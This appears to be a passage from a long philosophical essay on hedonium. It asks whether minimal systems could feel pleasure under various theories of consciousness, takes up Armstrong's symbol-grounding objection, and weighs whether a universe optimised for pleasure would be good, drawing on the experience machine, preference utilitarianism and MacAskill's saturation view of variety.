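The theory would also change what hedonium is made of. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes work in which a simple model of a standard computer simulates a small integrated system. The computer reproduces the system's behavior, but its parts affect one another in a different pattern, and according to the theory, that pattern determines experience. If this is right, Bostrom's AI would be mistaken to convert matter into computronium to run happy minds, because hedonium would need hardware built with the right physical connections. Even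 then, a high score would show only that there was a lot of experience, so Aaronson's network might be enormously conscious without feeling pleasure or pain.

### Is there always a smallest subject?

Albantakis, who has helped develop integrated information theory, thinks that anyone with a complete theory of consciousness will have to accept such consequences. A complete theory states conditions that are sufficient for consciousness, and some system must be the simplest one that meets them. It is unscientific to add a minimum size or a requirement for living tissue merely to exclude a system that makes us uncomfortable, unless the addition also explains something.

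This is a good argument that there is a simplest subject, but that subject could still be large. Mallatt defends a rival theory, neurobiological naturalism, which holds that consciousness is an evolved feature of complex brains. If that is true, the simplest conscious system is a complex brain, and hedonium would have to contain one.

Shevlin sees two problems with accepting that simple systems are conscious. First, we tend to think that conscious beings matter morally, so we would have to extend some moral concern to a robot that a computer scientist built in a weekend. Second, if a theory of consciousness is meant to organize our existing judgments, contradicting one of the firmest is a defect.

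These are reasons to hesitate, but they don't show that the robot feels nothing. Evidence could hardly settle the matter either way. Researchers can compare trials in which a person notices a picture with trials in which they don't. Doerig and colleagues point out that there are no such comparisons for small networks, so we can't determine by observation which networks feel anything. Anyone who estimates the probability that seven neurons feel pleasure is extrapolating from brains with billions of neurons.

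### Adding a condition

Many researchers would rather say that the small system lacks something it would need to feel pleasure. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a shared workspace takes it in and broadcasts it to the rest of the mind. The Conscious Turing Machine is a formal version of this theory.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* describes how five neurons might come close to meeting these conditions. Two respond to different inputs and serve as perception. A third controls what enters the workspace, and a fourth processes it there. The fourth then sends the result back to the first two and to a fifth, which moves a robotic limb. A few more neurons might be enough to satisfy the theory fully.

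They call the worry about such systems the small model objection, and note that it affects most functional theories, because theorists prefer simple theories, which simple systems can satisfy more easily. They suggest that anyone who makes the objection must have in mind some further condition X that people meet and five neurons don't. X should be plausible and supported by the science of consciousness, so that it isn't just a way to end the discussion.

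X might be the ability to think, the ability to act as an agent, or a point of view. Some theorists explain having a point of view as distinguishing the changes you cause from those you don't. For example, when you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, but you don't believe that the room has moved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a five-neuron system could have any of these three things, but they think that programs built around a language model, with stored beliefs, desires and plans, could have all of them.

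If they are right, hedonium would have to be larger than Bostrom's bare reward circuitry, which never acts and so has no effects to distinguish from other events. But it might not have to be much larger. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a program could gain a point of view by keeping a list of the changes its actions have caused. Such a list takes few resources to keep, and an engineer who wanted to meet the condition with the fewest resources would make it as short as possible.

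Shevlin describes the same difficulty for higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious if its subject has a thought about it. A computer scientist could connect a camera to a processor and add a monitor that records the processor's state. A defender of the theory can reply that the monitor's records aren't really thoughts. Someone then has to explain what a thought is, and the computer scientist may be able to build that easily too. Heathwood's theory raised a similar question about what counts as a desire. Shevlin thinks it is harder to reply that a system doesn't really have what a theory requires when the theory uses technical terms such as "workspace", because theorists introduced those terms to explain consciousness and can't easily say that their meaning needs a separate account.

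Schwitzgebel discusses ten features that might be essential to consciousness, several of which would matter to a builder of hedonium:

- Access: an experience must be available for reasoning, memory or report, and can't occur in a cognitive dead end.
- Flexible integration: it must be able to interact with other thoughts and experiences, and not just form part of a reflex.
- Intentionality: it must be about something.
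- Unity: experiences that a subject has at the same time must belong to one larger experience.

If access is essential to pleasure, Bostrom's AI discards too much. Without memory, language or planning, the subject has nothing left that could use the pleasure. The AI would have to keep something that could, such as a memory that could later make the subject seek the pleasure again.

A word that someone sees too briefly to notice can affect what they do next, but they can't report it. This seems to support the idea that access is essential to consciousness. But researchers find out what people are conscious of largely by asking them, so they would tend to find consciousness and access together whether or not access is essential. Schwitzgebel concludes that we don't know which of the ten features are essential.

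Shevlin suggests judging the system as a whole instead of looking for a single mechanism. We already associate consciousness with some degree of general intelligence, which people and many animals have and simple robots lack. If our criteria for consciousness included it, trivial systems would not qualify, and hedonium would have to be something like an animal, able to cope with a range of situations. Shevlin offers this only as a sketch, and its weakness is that it relies on behavior. Behavior is a reasonable guide to which creatures are conscious, but some patients who can't move or speak are fully conscious. A builder might also make hedonium much more competent without making any of it more conscious.

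### Theories that apply only to people

A defender can also agree that the simple system feels nothing and restrict the theory to human beings. On what Albantakis calls a cautious reading, global workspace theory is only the claim that broadcasting is enough for consciousness in healthy adults, so no five-neuron robot could refute it.

Shevlin points out that such a theory is incomplete. If the mechanism produces consciousness in people but not in a robot, people must have something else that matters, which the theory leaves out. Doerig and colleagues describe a dilemma. If we take a theory to describe a simple computation, it implies that tiny networks are conscious. We could instead take it to describe whatever the human brain does, but then we can't use it to judge whether infants, octopuses or machines are conscious.

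The theory doesn't help us judge hedonium either, because it doesn't imply any probability, high or low, that the bare circuit feels pleasure. An agent would have to get that probability elsewhere, perhaps from its general sense of how much a circuit resembles a brain. The theory directly supports only one design, a human brain in intense pleasure, which would take a lot of resources to build and run.

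Even a theory of human consciousness must specify which brains it covers. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a scan of a man whose brain volume is much smaller than normal, yet he lives an ordinary life and is as conscious as anyone else. Less volume doesn't necessarily mean proportionally fewer neurons, so an engineer can't infer from this case how many cells could be removed. But it shows that a conscious human brain can differ a good deal from textbook examples, and it would be rash to assume that nothing smaller would work.

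### Four Napoleons

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, raised a different objection. In the thought experiment of the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. His answers look fluent, yet he understands nothing. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, agrees with Searle that rules for rearranging symbols don't by themselves give the symbols meaning. He disagrees about what does, and illustrates this with four cases:

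1. Napoleon directs his troops at Waterloo.
2. A robot takes Napoleon's place and thinks and acts exactly as he would.
3. A virtual Napoleon directs virtual troops in a simulation of the battle.
4. A brain appears by chance out of the thermal radiation of a black hole. It lasts for a day and, by sheer coincidence, goes through exactly the thoughts that Napoleon had at Waterloo.

Searle would draw the line after the human Napoleon, because he thinks living brains are special. Armstrong would draw it before the accidental brain. The robot's word for "cavalry" corresponds to real horsemen, and the virtual Napoleon's corresponds to virtual horsemen. Each can predict what will happen if he orders a charge, and can find out that he was wrong. The accidental brain has no troops, and its symbols correspond to nothing around it. We take its thoughts to be about Waterloo only because we have heard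 of Napoleon.

Armstrong thinks the simplest kind of hedonium resembles the accidental brain. A program could keep a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and print over and over that it is supremely happy. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same output would mean that the program was supremely miserable. Nothing in the program itself makes the counter a measure of happiness.

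The prediction-error machine in the last section has a similar problem. It predicts 0, receives 1 and computes a difference of plus one. The arithmetic is the same whether the number is a reward, which makes the result better than predicted, or a penalty, which makes it worse. If the machine also acted to get higher numbers, the penalty reading would be harder to defend, because it would be strange to say that the machine was pursuing penalties. An engineer who left out action to save power might have no way to tell whether the result was hedonium or dolorium.

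This objection is weaker if pleasure is a feeling of its own, since a toothache wouldn't become pleasant if everyone started calling it pleasure. But then the engineer has to know which physical states have the feeling, and can't learn that from the program either.

### What a happy program would have to do

Armstrong suggests three ways to check that a program's symbols have meaning. The program might predict events successfully. Its symbols might be related to one another in so many ways that only one interpretation makes sense, as a lost script becomes readable once there are enough inscriptions. Or a state might have the features we would expect. Nostalgia for childhood, for example, should arise when someone sees a house like the one they grew up in. This last evidence is stronger if nobody deliberately programmed the features in.

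To pass these checks, hedonium has to be larger than it first appears. Suppose the blissful moment includes a memory of an earlier happy day. If someone renamed the "memory" part of the program "spatula", an outside observer should still be able to work out that it is memory. For that, the program has to store, retrieve and use many memories, and Armstrong thinks it must do this every time it runs. If it only contains a pointer to a memory system somewhere else, someone could replace what is stored there and change the meaning of the whole program without touching the program itself.

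An expectation should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. If a trillion identical copies of the program all expect a sweet taste and all receive one, their expectation is always right, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. One could answer that each copy would have been surprised by a bitter taste, even though none ever gets one. That answer wouldn't satisfy him in a similar case. Part of a person's identity may be the belief that they could explore the space around them, but in a universe packed with hedonium there is nowhere to go. If the program can never explore, replacing "could explore" with "couldn't explore" wouldn't change how it runs.

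Identical copies also raise the possibility that running the program everywhere is no better than running it once and replaying the recording. Armstrong treats that as a lesser problem, along with a technical worry about codebooks. A complicated enough codebook can match the states of a happy program to those of a suffering one. If the codebook is much longer than the program, it seems fair to say that the suffering is in the codebook. But the same codebook would work for every copy, so it might be tiny compared with all of them together. The worry doesn't seem serious, because the codebook is still far longer than any single copy, and each copy is supposed to feel pleasure on its own.

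Armstrong's view would ease a worry, raised by Bostrom and others, that an AI could commit "mind crimes" by simulating people in terrible situations so accurately that the simulated people suffer. If symbols need a world to give them meaning, an AI could predict that someone would be in agony without creating any agony, provided its prediction was only a description. The AI as a whole would still need to understand what agony is to avoid causing it.

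### How much of a world does a pleasure need?

Some readers of Armstrong's post defended the accidental Napoleon. They argued that to go through the same thoughts as the real one for a whole day, it must start in the same state and receive the same apparent sensations. In their view, it therefore reasons as well about its data as he did about his. It will soon die from causes it failed to foresee, but that can happen to anyone. One reader compared it to a mathematician, who reasons well about ideal circles that don't exist. Another replied that mathematicians choose ideal circles because these help us think about real, imperfect ones, whereas nobody chose the accidental brain's ideas for any purpose.

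The defense succeeds against the charge that the accidental brain is insane, but it is less clear whether the defense restores the brain's connection to Waterloo. Hedonium may not need to refer to anything so specific, though. If the brain seems to taste excellent brandy, it seems possible for it to enjoy the taste even though there never was any brandy. Armstrong's examples involve memory, expectation and nostalgia, which are all about something. Enjoying a sweet taste seems to depend much less on what it refers to, unless the intentionalists are right that every pleasure has an object.

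Another reader argued that what makes a system intelligent or meaningful may not be what makes it conscious, and that Armstrong had conflated the two. Even if consciousness does require a fairly complex system, the reader said, that only limits how densely anyone can pack pleasure into the universe. An animal might be as happy as a person, so the minimum complexity need not be anywhere near a human's. Armstrong replied that the minimum should be above human complexity, because there must be both a mind and an environment rich enough to make it a mind.

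Armstrong's reply seems too strong. A rat that licks its paws after tasting sugar needs an environment, but a simpler one than Napoleon would need. Even if Armstrong is right, the reader's point about density still holds. The emulated mind in the earlier example ran on 2 watts. If it also needed a virtual world that used another 2 watts, its pleasure per watt would halve, but would still be five times a person's.

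That calculation assumes that a virtual world is good enough. Armstrong accepts this, since someone who can never leave a simulation or find evidence of it can treat it as reality. One reader objected that a machine could then run the virtual world inside itself, and its symbols would have meaning without any contact with the outside. That would help a builder of hedonium, who could put a small subject and a small world in each unit and copy the unit. Unlike in the case of the accidental Napoleon, the inner world would keep running and respond to what the subject did.

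Aaronson draws the line in the same place as Armstrong, but for a different reason. He thinks consciousness may require irreversible physical processes, which leave lasting traces on their surroundings, and that the accidental brain is reversible. Reversible computers could in theory run hedonium on very little power because they never erase information, but if Aaronson is right, they might not feel anything.

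The most direct challenge to Armstrong came from wireheading, in which electrodes or some other device stimulate a brain's pleasure circuits. Someone could fill the universe with wireheaded people, or even with their disembodied brains. They would seem to feel a great deal of pleasure while doing almost nothing. If a brain can feel pleasure this way, it is hard to see why a computer version of it would need a rich and varied life to do the same.

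Armstrong doubts that it would work. He asks in what way wireheads are still human if they never have other experiences and never use their memories. If surgeons could remove most of such a brain without changing anything that happens in it, perhaps that part has already gone in every way that matters. This might persuade someone who cares about human lives, but it doesn't show that the pleasure has gone too. A better reason for doubt is that stimulating a brain can produce "wanting" without "liking", as it did in rats, so a wirehead who keeps pressing the button may not be enjoying it.

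Dreams are perhaps a better case. A woman who dreams of flying may enjoy it enormously, although nothing in her bedroom corresponds to the clouds. Armstrong could answer that her ideas of flight and clouds got their meaning while she was awake. That is plausible, but it suggests that a past connection with the world can be enough. A builder could then copy the brain of someone who had lived a full life and keep each copy in a pleasant dream, without providing a world.

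The copies may or may not inherit the meaning, but Armstrong's later posts make it easier to think that they would. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, he argues that how an agent uses its symbols is evidence of what they mean, because the agent developed them by interacting with the world. For example, the word "gavagai" probably means "rabbit" if something furry is always present when an agent uses it, and more likely refers to a meal if there is never any fur. A copied brain would keep all the internal connections behind its use of symbols. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he treats meaning as depending on how closely an internal variable tracks something outside. A thermostat tracks temperature poorly, so it hardly has beliefs about it. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and a small subject in a small world could have a little of it.

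At the end of the original post, Armstrong considers a universe full of more complex agents, who vary, make choices, explore and interact with one another, and are as happy as such agents can be. He says he probably wouldn't object, though he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for it. It would count as hedonium by Shulman's definition, as long as nothing could feel as much pleasure using fewer resources.

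## Would a universe of hedonium be good?

Suppose that every unit of hedonium really feels pleasure, and that its builders make no dolorium by mistake. Hedonistic total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus pain, so it implies that a universe full of hedonium would be better than any other universe that anyone could make from the same resources.

The conclusion depends on the whole theory, not only on the claim that pleasure is the only good. Egoistic hedonists, who care only about their own pleasure, have no reason to build something for others to enjoy. Someone who wants the highest average pleasure would gain nothing by copying the happiest possible being. Someone who thinks we should make existing people happy, but have no reason to create new happy people, could leave the rest of the universe empty.

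Total utilitarianism also implies that enough hedonium would make up for terrible losses. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft about how to rank possible populations. If only the total counts, a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, plus enough lives barely worth living, would be better than a billion galaxies of bliss. By the same reasoning, tormenting everyone now alive would be an improvement if it led to enough extra hedonium. Hedonists can answer that nobody will face this choice and that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. These answers may explain why the implication sounds so bad, but hedonists still have to accept it.

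### Is our reluctance a mistake?

One defense of hedonium is that people who dislike the idea confuse value with its usual signs. A cook who has only seen red tomatoes might throw away a ripe green one. Similarly, pleasure has always come with animal bodies, company and changes of scene, so hedonium may seem less valuable without them even if only the pleasure ever mattered.

Suppose one person spends ten seconds on a beach, while another spends five seconds there and is then teleported to a waterfall for five more. Every second is equally pleasant. Many of us would choose the second trip. According to this defense, we do so because we imagine that the change adds excitement, but the example already includes that excitement in how pleasant each second is. If the waterfall is only as pleasant as the beach even with the excitement of arriving, it must be slightly less pleasant without it. Once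 we correct for this, the two trips should seem equally good.

This is a fair warning against counting novelty twice, but it works only against people who like variety because it is pleasant. Someone can want to see a waterfall as well as a beach without believing that the change adds pleasure. The example isolates the question of whether anything besides pleasure matters, since the pleasures are equal, but it leaves that question open. Ten seconds is also too short for a good test. Many people would prefer a thousand years of travel to a thousand equally pleasant years on one beach, and a moment's excitement can't explain that preference.

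A more ambitious argument is meant to prove that value is a sum. The first premise is that anyone who prefers one outcome to another must be able to point to a difference between them. The second is that a complete description of conscious experience leaves out nothing about the world. The conclusion is that every difference that matters is already in the description of individual experiences, so combining them adds no value, and the value of an outcome is the total value of the experiences in it.

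Not everyone would accept the second premise. The philosopher G. E. Moore, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if neither contained any minds. But the last step fails even if the premises are true. A full score includes every note of a melody, yet nobody judges a melody by adding up how good each note is. Likewise, a complete description of two experiences is enough to tell whether they are alike, so a person can value variety without appealing to anything beyond the experiences.

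The premises show at most that value depends only on experiences. Many rules for ranking worlds meet that condition. Suppose one world contains two moments worth 6 and 4, and another contains two worth 5 each. Their totals are equal, but the first world is better if we rank worlds by their best moment, and the second is better if we rank them by their worst.

### The felt goodness of pleasure

Another argument for hedonium starts from what pleasure feels like. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks our idea of intrinsic goodness comes from the good one, and that pleasure is therefore intrinsically good by definition.

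Moore's objection to definitions of this kind was that "Is pleasure good?" seems to be an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. Rawlette accepts that a torturer's pleasure, considered by itself, is as good as an equal pleasure felt by somebody nursing an injured bird, although the torturer's is part of something dreadful because a disposition to enjoy cruelty does so much harm. If the origins and consequences of a pleasure make no difference to its intrinsic value, it can hardly matter that a pleasure in hedonium belongs to no life.

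The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this kind of argument fails even if we have special, direct knowledge of our feelings. From such knowledge we learn what a feeling is like, which is one more fact about what exists. If goodness is something over and above such facts, we can't discover it by knowing the feeling. If goodness is identical to some natural property, we still have to work out which one, and we can't learn that from how pleasure feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that arguments from how pleasure feels could show at most that pleasure is enough for value, not that nothing else has any. Rawlette's argument might therefore persuade us that hedonium would be good, but not that it would be better than everything else we could make.

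Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he thinks it foolish to scorn optimized pleasure. To someone who could feel it, he writes, it would be "something oceanic, titanic, breathtaking", and nothing like a drugged laboratory rat. This is a good answer to anyone who dislikes hedonium because of how it would look, since a brain in love also looks unimpressive from the outside. However, the most efficient hedonium might feel only faint pleasure, which Carlsmith's description wouldn't fit.

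### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user floating in its tank might be convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just to have the experience of it. He concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience".

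Most people who read the example agree with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants in a study by Dan Weijers were against plugging in. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 percent of their participants preferred reality.

It is less clear that a love of reality explains these answers. Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking people to imagine already living in a machine and being able to leave. The results led him to think that people mainly dislike giving up the life they know, whether or not it is real. *Experience machine experiments* mentions Basil Smith's alternative explanation that people want to keep their existing relationships, which would be a sensible preference rather than a bias.

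Weijers tried to remove such influences. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 16 percent of 79 people said they would plug into Nozick's original machine, but 54.5 percent of 82 people given a revised version said that a stranger should choose the machine life. Weijers had cut irrelevant details, asked people to choose for a stranger, and made neither option the status quo. Each change accounted for between 12 and 16 percentage points of the difference.

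Much of the original reluctance therefore had little to do with contact with reality. But if people cared only about pleasure and accepted that the machine would provide more of it, nearly all should have chosen it for Boris, and almost half did not. Hedonists can say that this half still didn't fully believe the story, or that they value contact with reality only because it usually leads to pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second explanation can be reversed, since pleasure may seem valuable only because it helps to produce friendship and achievement.

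The experience machine supports the case against hedonium because someone in the machine at least seems to have friends and a career, while a bare pleasure circuit lacks even that appearance. A person who rejects the machine therefore has more reason to reject the circuit. But the example also weakens the case, because plugging in means abandoning a life, and nobody loses one when a builder turns a barren asteroid into hedonium.

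A story by Carlsmith shows why this matters. Phoebe, a physicist, has signed a notarized statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbor Allan, who has become a hedonist, kidnaps her and puts her in one anyway, and she feels more pleasure than before. Carlsmith finds this horrible mostly because she had refused. No one on the asteroid has refused anything, so that objection doesn't apply there. It would apply in full if the builders also wanted the matter in Phoebe's house or her body.

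### An oyster, a composer and a butterfly

Plato argued that a life of pure pleasure, without memory or even the thought that one was pleased, would be the life of an oyster. In a modern version by the philosopher Roger Crisp, a soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, whose pleasure is faint but can last as long as the soul likes. Even if each of Haydn's 77 years contained a thousand times as much pleasure as a year of the oyster's life, an oyster that lived more than 77,000 years would have more pleasure in total, but many people would still choose to be Haydn.

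Hedonists can say that we imagine being bored for most of those 77,000 years, but an oyster wouldn't be bored. They could also follow John Stuart Mill, who thought that some pleasures are better in quality, not just larger. Critics reply that such a difference in quality must be either a difference in the amount of pleasure or a difference in some other value. Even if Mill was right, a builder could maximize higher pleasures, perhaps by endlessly repeating the moment when Haydn finished a symphony.

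The EA Forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* considers repetition of this kind. Its author imagines a looping simulation of a man at the moment his girlfriend accepts his proposal, without the relationship that led up to it. If the densest pleasure turned out to be that of an excitable butterfly drinking nectar, a maximizer would fill the universe with that single experience. The author would prefer happy lives, real or simulated. So far, only living beings have felt pleasure, so anyone who increased pleasure was usually improving lives. That may stop being true once engineers can produce pleasure without improving lives.

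Even company might be inefficient. A simulated person who meets others has to mentally represent each of them, and people are more complicated than rocks and trees. Simulating a thousand people who each live alone might therefore take less computation than simulating a thousand neighbors. If so, a hedonist would choose the solitary lives unless company increased each person's happiness by a larger factor than it increased the computation required.

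Some hedonists hope that this can't happen, because only something with beliefs, plans and a sense of its own past could feel pleasure. The essay compares them to an economist who claims that gross domestic product is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that it wouldn't be worth pursuing if it stopped tracking people's welfare. That economist really cares about welfare, even if GDP always tracks it. Likewise, anyone who is relieved to hear that hedonium would have to resemble a human life probably cares about more than pleasure. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to hedonists who would welcome the butterflies, a position the essay treats as conceivable but absurd.

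One utilitarian reader of the essay expected hedonium to look very different. If the pleasure a mind can feel grows faster than its computing power, the best future would contain huge, interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences. That claim about engineering could be false. That reader and another also argued that real hedonists are uncertain about ethics, so they would think for a long time before replacing happy lives with anything.

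Moral uncertainty keeps people from choosing hedonium only if they weigh moral theories in certain ways. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that total hedonism is true and a 90 percent chance that rich lives are what matter, and she has to choose between hedonium and a flourishing civilization. If she scores the better outcome under each theory as 1 and the other as 0, civilization wins by 0.9 to 0.1. But she might instead give civilization a value of 1 under both theories, and hedonium a value of 1,000 under hedonism and 0 under the other theory. Hedonium then has an expected value of 100, against 1 for civilization.

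Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, compare several such methods and find that their results don't agree. They tentatively conclude that, among outcomes better than extinction, the fairest methods give more influence to theories on which value has no upper limit. Total hedonism is such a theory, so moral uncertainty might push people toward hedonium. As a safer option, the first reader also promised not to impose a future that others would reject, even if completely certain of hedonism.

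### Beings whose wishes are easy to grant

People who reject hedonism may still face a similar problem. According to preference utilitarianism, beings getting what they want is what matters. Its version of utilitronium would be whatever has the most satisfied preferences per unit of resources, and the easiest way to satisfy a preference is to create one that is already satisfied. A builder could make billions of small minds whose only desire is that seven be prime.

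How small such a mind could be depends on what counts as having a preference. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes a test that works for any physical structure, using a simple model of the world in which each of many cells is always in one of a few states. For every possible utility function u, the test asks how likely it is that someone who wanted to maximize u would have chosen this structure s. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that u is the structure's goal:

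P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

The structure's welfare is its average utility over all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities. The value of a whole history is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every time.

Suppose a device keeps a lamp lit, and the prior probability is 0.1 that its goal is a lit lamp and 0.9 that it has no goal. Someone who wanted the lamp lit would choose this device half the time, while someone with no goal would choose it one time in a hundred. The probability that the device's goal is a lit lamp is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 0.85, so the device counts as about 85 percent of a satisfied preference whenever the lamp is on.

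Oesterheld suggests a prior that favors simple goals. This seems reasonable for explaining behavior, but it would also reward a builder for making simple devices. He warns that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate any comparison between histories, in which case his proposal might need revision. Counting only conscious beings' preferences would exclude the lamp but not the minds that care only about prime numbers. The EA Forum essay adds that a sophisticated being might want to go on living. Switching it off would then count against the builder, who would therefore design beings without that wish.

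Preference utilitarians can reply more convincingly that a preference gives us a reason to satisfy it once it exists, but no reason to create it. We should give a thirsty child water, but we don't benefit her by making her thirsty so that we can give her water. This removes the reason to build utilitronium, but it also implies that the wishes a child will one day fulfill don't make it any better to bring her into the world.

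### Longer lists of goods

On an objective list theory, several things make a life go well, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, whether or not the person enjoys or wants all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If the list is long, that future lacks almost everything on it. A hedonist would think that people who spend the same resources on rich and varied lives are wasting most of those resources.

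A list makes it harder to fill the universe with tiny units, but it doesn't rule out repetition. Suppose friendship is on the list and nobody can have much of a friendship with an exact copy of themselves. A builder then needs at least two different people, and probably a community. But the builder could still copy whole communities, as one reader of MacAskill's draft pointed out. The reader thought many copies of an improved Earth would not be obviously worse than a more varied universe, and that seems right.

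The goods on the list might also have minimal physical bases. If knowledge and friendship are good, a builder could look for the smallest mind that knows one fact and the smallest pair of minds that are friends, perhaps two that met once and liked each other. Defenders of the list can insist that these goods count only in beings of the right kind, and the EA Forum essayist, replying to a reader, suggested that they can do this more comfortably than hedonists can. We can easily say that knowledge matters in a person and not in a language model, but it is harder to say that a pleasure matters in a person and not in a momentary copy of that person.

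Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be closer to the product of its scores on different factors than to their sum. In one example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one score is so low. If happiness, autonomy and diversity multiply in this way, a universe of hedonium could have a perfect score for happiness and still be worth almost nothing. Under the same rule, other futures could also lose most of their value by scoring low on a factor that nobody had thought of.

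### A value on variety

Yudkowsky made a similar point about human values in *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind that had nearly all of them but lacked our dislike of repetition. It might spend the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". MacAskill quotes the passage and reports Katja Grace's reply that it doesn't seem hard to specify something much better.

Many people share the intuition behind Yudkowsky's example. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different, and finds the second group more valuable. MacAskill's version is harder for a hedonist to dismiss. In a world he calls Variety, a vast number of very different people all have excellent lives. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is a copy of the happiest person in Variety.

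He shows that anyone who prefers Variety has to give up a common assumption. Making everyone in Variety as happy as its happiest person seems to be an improvement, since it benefits some and harms nobody. The new world has exactly the same levels of happiness as Homogeneity, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good. Homogeneity must then be better than Variety.

MacAskill would give up the idea that only levels of happiness matter. He proposes instead that similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate. A toy version of his view uses a three-by-three grid whose cells stand for kinds of experience. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad, and the other eight are for stronger ones. A strong experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and all neighboring cells, including diagonal ones. A cell that has received total welfare x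 adds x/(x + 1) to the value of the world, so no cell can add more than 1.

| World | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of experience, in a cell halfway along a side | 72 | 5.54 |
| The same kind, with a hundred times the welfare | 7,200 | 5.995 |
| Eight kinds, with equal shares | 72 | 7.90 |

The single kind reaches only six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies there are. Under the square-root rule for combining pleasures, efficient circuits still received nearly all the power, but here no gain in efficiency can make up for the missing kinds. A builder also couldn't get around this limit by changing one small detail in each copy, because very similar experiences fall close together.

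In the full theory, the number of kinds would be enormous and saturation would set in slowly. Trillions of trillions of copies might add value almost in proportion to their number, so MacAskill's view allows for a great deal of hedonium. He also prefers to apply the view to experiences rather than to whole lives. The ideal future might then resemble a vast collection of brief, intense and very different pleasures, none of which belonged to a life. That would answer Yudkowsky's complaint about repetition but would hardly satisfy someone who wanted happy lives.

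MacAskill's main argument for variety is that we want it within a life. Given a very long life, most of us wouldn't choose to repeat our best moment forever, even with a guarantee that we would never be bored. A reader of the EA Forum essay, who had learned a form of meditation that produces intense pleasure, found that the pleasure became boring after about ten minutes, although it was no less intense. Hedonists can reply that boredom is unpleasant, so the reader's total pleasure must have fallen. They can also say that people can't really imagine a life without boredom, even when MacAskill stipulates one.

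A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that variety is good because it benefits the people who live with it. Copies of one person would never meet anybody different, and would be bored unless someone deceived them about their world. This explains the intuition about Homogeneity well. But pleasure circuits never meet anyone, so if this explanation is right, our liking for variety gives us no reason to object to identical circuits.

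The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits no one. MacAskill answers that the same is true within a life, since someone who varies her experiences gives up the best one at some moments. He adds that anyone who values nature or art for its own sake must sometimes accept the same kind of loss.

MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious difficulty. If bad experiences also count for less as they accumulate, then in a world that already contains enough suffering of some kind, it could be right to add an arbitrarily large amount of it in exchange for one faintly pleasant life. If bad experiences always count in full while good ones don't, preventing even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could matter more than everything else. A hedonist who adds up pleasures and pains avoids the first result but not the second,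 because for any good future there is a hell so large that even a tiny chance of it would matter more. This hedonist also has to accept the billion billion galaxies of suffering.

### How much could be lost?

These disagreements matter more if only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is so on most plausible views. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically reach a value of 1, and they call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. On this scale, a future worth 0.3 is as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 70 percent chance of extinction.

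On a linear view, such as total hedonism, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best future. To come close to the best future, people would also have to use those resources in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the most efficient arrangement to be far better than almost all others. It might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or "a brief and simple experience of bliss" on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In the earlier illustrative figures, the same power produced 150 units of pleasure in people and 180,000 in circuits. On those figures, a universe full of happy people would be worth less than a thousandth as much as one full of the circuits.

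Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives around the Sun. On a linear view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guarantee of that utopia. A linear hedonist who thought hedonium was the best use of resources would have to prefer the gamble. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that taking it may still be wrong, because it would risk other people's lives. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren because it has a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value. A hedonist can believe that hedonium would be vastly better than the common-sense utopia and still think the utopia wonderful.

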